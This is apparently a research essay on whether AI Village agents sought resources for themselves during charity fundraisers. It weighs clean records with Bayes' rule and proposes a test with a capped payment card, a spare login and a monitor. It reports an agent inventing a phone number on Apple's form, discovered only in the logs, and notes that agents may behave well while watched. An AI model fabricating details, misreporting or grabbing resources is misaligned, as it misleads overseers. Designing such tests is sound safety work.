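An upper bound describes what the data can exclude. Somebody who already has an opinion may want to know how much to change it, and Bayes' rule gives the answer. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular agent is disposed to seek resources for itself. Suppose also that such an agent would have only a 10% chance of producing a visible incident during the campaign, and that other agents never produce one. After a campaign with no incident, the probability is:

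(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 1) = 0.18 / 0.98 ≈ 18%

The clean record has moved the suspicion by less than two percentage points. The result depends heavily on the 10%, as the table shows.

| Chance that a resource-seeking agent produces a visible incident | Suspicion after seeing none (starting from 20%) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 2% |

Plausible assumptions can give a figure as low as 10%. The agent has to try something during the campaign, get far enough to leave a trace, and have somebody notice. If the chances of these are 50%, 40% and 50%, the combined chance is 10%. These are guesses, but they don't seem too pessimistic for the 2025 agents. The 2026 agents were more capable, so their chance of getting far enough to leave a trace should be higher. But they also produced far more material for the same small team to read, which lowers the chance that somebody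 would notice.

A positive finding would be much stronger evidence than a negative one. Suppose an agent without the disposition has a 2% chance of producing something that looks like an incident, perhaps by misreading a form. Seeing one would then raise the probability that the agent has the disposition from 20% to about 56%.

### The case for and against field experiments

This lopsidedness is typical of what Kapoor and colleagues call open-world evaluations, which give agents a few long, messy tasks in real settings. Researchers judge the results mainly by reading what the agent did instead of by a single score. Tekofsky co-wrote the paper, so it is not a wholly detached view of the Village, but it describes the method's weaknesses at some length.

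The argument for testing agents in real settings is that they do things there that nobody thought to test for. Kapoor and colleagues ran an evaluation of their own, in which Claude Opus 4.6 (the model that opened the main donation page in 2026) had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, but it made up a phone number when Apple's form required one, even though it had asked the researchers for help when it couldn't find some login details. Apple approved the app, and the researchers found out about the made-up number only because they read the logs.

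In the same logs, waiting for Apple's decision was expensive because the agent kept checking the status of the app. Partway through the wait, it reorganised the work without any prompting and cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. An agent that generally wanted more computing power could have used the wait as a reason to keep using it. However, this is only one run, and the researchers had told the agent that it was under evaluation.

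The other advantage is long duration. The Manifold loan went wrong over days, through a theft, a memory note and a colleague's warnings, and a half-hour test probably would not have reproduced that. Final scores would also have missed it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, object that agent benchmarks usually report only whether the agent passed or failed. Reporting only a fundraiser's total, such as $1,984, would likewise leave out what the agents did to raise it.

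Against this, Kapoor and colleagues list several limits that apply to the fundraisers with full force:

- Nobody can repeat a run exactly, and differences between runs of one agent can exceed the differences between agents.
- The transcripts of a long task can reach hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read), and no single pass is sure to find everything of note.
- Human help blurs what the agent achieved by itself.
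- The internet changes, so a test repeated a year later is a different test.

Kapoor and colleagues see such evaluations as most useful for showing what an agent *can* do, since one success is enough for that. Whether agents seek resources for themselves depends on what they *tend* to do, and a few runs without an incident show very little about that. The same limit applies to Kapoor and colleagues' response to the concern that models may know they are being tested. An agent that publishes an app has shown that it can, whether or not it knew about the test. They accept that evaluations of alignment are different, because a model may behave well on purpose while someone is watching.

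The Village does well on the paper's recommendation to publish logs and fairly well on documenting interventions, since the operators' messages appear in the chat. It falls short on the first recommendation, to state beforehand what the evaluation measures. The operators set out to see how agents would raise money. The question of whether agents sought resources for themselves came later, and nothing in the campaigns was designed to answer it.

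The Village also put little pressure on its agents. They always had a help address and ran with cybersecurity safeguards on, according to *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, and nobody rewarded them for success. The OpenAI agents mostly had impossible tasks, sometimes without those safeguards. The operators suspect that the lack of reward is why their own agents did not turn to desperate measures. If they are right, good behavior in the Village may not predict how agents behave under more pressure.

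### A better test

A better test would make a resource-seeking agent easier to detect, and include enough comparable runs that finding none would be informative. It need not be a large project. The AI Village research stream at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, already invites people to run experimental versions of the Village to test specific hypotheses.

Each run could give one agent two weeks to raise money for a charity, along with a payment card limited to $200. The agent would then have a balance it could misuse, which agents lacked in both fundraisers. The operators would provide the $200, and donations would still go through a charity page, so donors' money would not be at risk.

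The campaign should need only about $50 of the money, perhaps for advertising, which leaves a surplus of $150. In half the runs, the instructions would require the agent to return whatever was left, and in the other half they would not mention it. Money left in the account would not show that the agent sought resources for itself, since an agent can leave it there by doing nothing. Stronger evidence would be a deliberate act, such as moving the surplus to another account, buying computing time for a purpose nobody assigned, or reporting a smaller balance than the real one.

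The agent would also get some access that the task does not need, such as a login to a cloud service with a few dollars of credit. The setup notes should list the login among other ordinary details, because an obvious temptation might look like a trap. Researchers would see whether the agent used the login, made extra keys, or tried to keep its access after the deadline. A further week with no assigned goal would give it time to do so.

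#### Matched runs

The runs need to differ in one respect at a time, with the model, scaffold, starting memory and length held fixed. The most informative comparison would change the goal. To test Omohundro's argument, some runs should include an agent that has the same $200 and spare login but has to write a quiz. Researchers could also tell some agents that people would review everything they did, and not tell others. Agents might still suspect a test, but this comparison would give some idea of how much being watched matters.

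Agents should work alone in these runs, so that one agent's idea cannot spread to the rest. Tekofsky reports that when the operators gave Village goals to a single agent, it typically did about as well as the whole group.

If every incident were detected, 29 runs without one would lower the 95% upper bound for that setup to 10%, and 59 would lower it to 5%. At the Village's June 2026 costs of about $670 per agent per month, 29 two-week runs would cost roughly $10,000, and more with the most expensive models. Comparing setups requires incidents as well as runs. For example, five of 30 fundraising agents might keep money while none of 30 quiz writers did. If the goal made no difference, the probability of a split that lopsided in that direction would be about 2.6%.

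#### Rules fixed in advance

The researchers should write down what counts as an incident before the first run, because almost anything an agent does can look sinister or innocent afterwards. The five questions applied earlier to the fundraisers could be a starting point but would need to be more precise. For example, an incident could include any transfer of more than $1 to an account that neither the charity nor an approved seller controls. The rules should also cover accidents, viewers' suggestions and cases where a fact is missing. Two people would then code each transcript separately, without knowing which version of the test it came from.

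The researchers would also need to know what share of incidents the coders miss. To estimate this, they could plant 20 invented incidents in copies of the transcripts and count how many the coders find. If the coders found 18, the researchers could replace the guess that reviewers catch half of all incidents with an estimate of 90%. They would then need 32 clean runs for the 10% bound, instead of the 59 needed at a detection rate of one half.

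Dry runs would show whether the card works and whether the agent notices the surplus. During the real runs, an automatic monitor of the kind Kapoor and colleagues recommend could alert the staff immediately. It should block only acts that could harm outsiders or break the cap, and log the rest, because stopping an agent at its first odd step would keep the staff from seeing what it would have done next. The test would still measure only what agents do with $150, and an agent that returns a small surplus might treat a large one differently.
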